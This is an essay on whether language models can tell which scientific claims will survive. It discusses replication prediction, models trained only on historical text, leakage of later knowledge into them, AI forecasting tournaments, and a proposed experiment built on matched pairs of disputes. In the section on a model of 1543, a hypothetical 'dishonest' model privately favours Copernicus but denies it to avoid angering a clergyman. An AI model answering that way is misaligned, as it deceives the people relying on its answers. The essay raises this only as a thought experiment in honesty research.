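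Using a p-value is different from judging a claim by its reputation, because a p-value is real evidence. But the formula doesn't use the claim's content, so a system that received p-values has to beat the formula before its score is evidence that it knows about human behaviour. Wording is another shortcut. In *The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues studied 299 replications and found that the language describing a study predicts whether it replicates, even after controlling for many features of the study and its authors.

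Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had language models play the participants in 14 studies and checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 score of 77%. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so if F1 treats replication as the positive class, a system that always answered "replicates" would score 78%. The replication results were also already public, so the test lacks the main advantage of using disputes settled after training.

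Even perfect information about true effects would not let a model predict the result of every replication, because chance also affects the new data. A failed replication also does not show that a claim is false. For an economics finding with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% probability that the true effect is close to zero. A failed replication of the same size raises their estimate only to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%.

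Language models that learn from journal articles may also learn the exaggerated effects those articles report. In SCORE, replications found effects less than half as large as the original ones. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models overestimated effects in social science experiments. Such overestimates are to be expected from a model trained mostly on original articles and seldom on replications, but they could have other causes.

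### Models that stop at a historical date

Historical text contains disputes that have since been settled, and several groups have trained models only on such text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists many of these models. Ranke-4B is a set of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, so that economists can test forecasts with a model trained only on text from before the events being forecast. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the larger models, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. The paper uses 2,344 historical events to test the model's knowledge and whether that knowledge stops at the cutoff.

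Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from *The New York Times* were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, and quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

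These tests measure foresight and invention. A dispute settled after the training data ends requires less of the model, since both answers are already in the training text and the model only has to favour the right one. There appears to be no published test of a historical base model on a matched set of such disputes.

The closest attempt is in physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, then on more physics texts, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model receives observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and has to explain why the physics it learned can't account for them. The task therefore reveals that the old physics fails, and any success reflects the rewards as well as the historical text. *GPT-1905*, from the same project, has a cutoff just before special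 relativity.

Later knowledge also leaks into these models through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues found that their model had learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations, despite a filter for anachronisms. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the chat version expressed doubt that there would be a second world war. So asking a model about the future is not enough to rule out a leak, because one conversation may not bring out the leaked facts it contains.

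Measuring surprise isn't enough either. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on year-by-year chronicles of events before and after its 1840 cutoff. Surprise rose gradually, starting before 1840, because court chroniclers wrote up each reign afterwards, and the chronicles for the years after 1820 date from 1856. Surprise also rose in other models of old text, even one whose training collection contained a work used in the test. A historical model may therefore know least about disputes from the last few decades before its cutoff, which are the ones a researcher would most like to ask about.

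Some critics expect any such test to fail. The Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* discusses an argument by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who imagine a language model from 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. They argue that it would have no way to decide between Galileo's claim that the Earth moves, which looked deluded but was right, and the astronomer Tycho Brahe's astrology, which really was deluded. This would follow if the model had only the frequency of each opinion to go on. But texts of the time also contained observations and predictions that a model could learn to connect, so the argument assumes an answer that training such a model could test.

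### A model of 1543

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong by participants in a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic, begins with a similar thought experiment. In 1543, someone asks "LatGPT", a model trained largely on church texts, whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. A dishonest model thinks he probably is, but denies it to avoid angering a clergyman. An honest model that isn't truth-seeking sincerely answers that he is wrong because the Pope disagrees. A truth-seeking model treats observations as a better guide than the Pope, and answers that Copernicus might be right, depending on how well his theory predicts new observations.

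The study defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge the beliefs stored in its parameters. This differs from tracking truth, which means making accurate predictions. A model whose training had already led it to favour Copernicus would track the truth on this point without challenging any of its beliefs. The definition also doesn't specify when a model should challenge its beliefs, so the study examines seven failures that it can try to measure, including parroting common wisdom, confirmation bias and inconsistency.

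Its measure of consistency is mutual predictability. A second, fixed model reads a model's answers to other questions and then predicts its answer to a new one. If the answers fit together, the prediction is easier. To make answers more consistent, the researchers used a bootstrap:

1. The model answers N questions separately.
2. It then answers each question again, with the other N − 1 questions and their answers in the prompt.
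3. It repeats the second step several times.

Repeated long enough, this favours sets of answers that predict one another well, and it needs no labels marking which answers are correct.

The measure correlated strongly with chatbots' rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But popularity is an odd standard for truth-seeking, since people may vote for what they already believe, as LatGPT's clergyman would have preferred answers that agreed with the Pope. The bootstrap made models less inclined to give merely acceptable answers. It did not make them better at forecasting events, and neither did any other kind of training in the study's tests of transfer between measures. About half the time, training on one measure failed to improve results on another or made them worse. Training on the outcomes of forecasting questions did make forecasts more consistent,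 but training for consistency did not make them more accurate.

This asymmetry makes sense because answers based on a coherent falsehood must agree with each other, as accurate answers must. If LatGPT's answers about the heavens mostly follow the Church, putting them in the prompt makes the next answer more likely to follow the Church. Small networks trained on Krestnikov's false rules had the same difficulty. The researchers describe the work as stage-setting and warn that it is not conclusive. They used modern models and did not train one on text from before 1543, so it is unknown what LatGPT would say about Copernicus.

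### Winning the Metaculus Cup

AI systems have become very good at forecasting events. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, compares success in such tournaments to exhibition results, but judges that the systems are now close to skilled human forecasters.

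The systems do much that a pretrained model can't do alone, so their result isn't equivalent to the test described above, even though the events happened after the models' cutoffs. They read the news, and some use datasets behind paywalls or combine models from several companies. Their developers also re-run them on past questions with snapshots of old data and adjust them to do better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one system that started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites within two minutes. Another system read election results in Amharic for a Metaculus question.

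A system that finds the election results can answer without any sense of which claims tend to fail. These questions also don't usually involve a dispute in which most of the training text backed the wrong side. General models without the special tools are only about six months behind, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have also had extensive training after pretraining. In *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, reinforcement learning that rewarded good Brier scores clearly improved a model's forecasts. A tournament winner's rank therefore can't show whether its judgement came from pretraining, from such rewards or from the articles it had just read.

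### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would use at least two base models without search, trained by the same method, one with a cutoff before a set of disputes was settled and one with a cutoff after. The ulcer dispute shows how to choose the claims. The Australian gastroenterologists who rejected Marshall's report in 1983 also rejected seven others from the same field and year. Any of those seven whose central claim later proved wrong would be a fair match for the bacterial theory. The researchers would also need accepted claims that were later overturned, each paired with an accepted claim that survived.

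Since even a truth-tracking model expects a specialist of 1985 to dismiss the bacteria, the prompt should introduce a textbook from decades later that is about to report how the matter ended. For each claim, the researchers would compute

score = log₂ [P("accepted") / P("rejected")]

and subtract the score of the claim that lost from the score of the claim that won. If the matching is good, a model that uses only the contradiction pattern has an average difference of zero. The later model should have a large positive difference. If it doesn't, the prompt is faulty. A positive difference in the earlier model would be evidence that it had weighed something besides reputation.

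This would still not show that corrections were responsible. To test that, the researchers would train two more copies of the earlier model, one without any correction text about older disputes and one with the evidence from that text but not the verdicts. They would replace the removed text with other text from the same period. If the original model does better than the copy without verdicts, the verdicts themselves helped. If only the copy without any correction text does worse, the benefit came from the evidence around the verdicts.

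Hindsight could bias the comparison even if no text from after the cutoff leaks into the training data. Libraries are more likely to have kept and scanned the writings of people who turned out to be right, so the winning claim may have more text from before the cutoff. The researchers should therefore also match the claims in each pair on the amount of such text. They should also test the model on facts known at the time, to check whether it scored zero only because it had never learned, for example, what gastritis is.

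Finding enough pairs is a practical obstacle. If a model identifies the right claim in a fifth of the pairs and picks at random in the rest, it will favour the right claim in 60% of them overall. Distinguishing that result from chance with a probability of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 195 pairs. There may not be that many well-matched disputes, and the earliest version of ChronoGPT comes 14 years too late for the ulcer dispute.

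Researchers could build a first version of this test more easily from replication results. The three rounds of the competition cover 303 claims, enough for at most about 140 pairs in which one claim replicated and another from the same round did not. Matching the pairs on p-value, field and wording would leave fewer. Researchers would also need a base model whose training data ends before the outcomes became public. Even with all 140 pairs, the test could reliably distinguish a model's accuracy from chance only if that accuracy were about 62% or higher.
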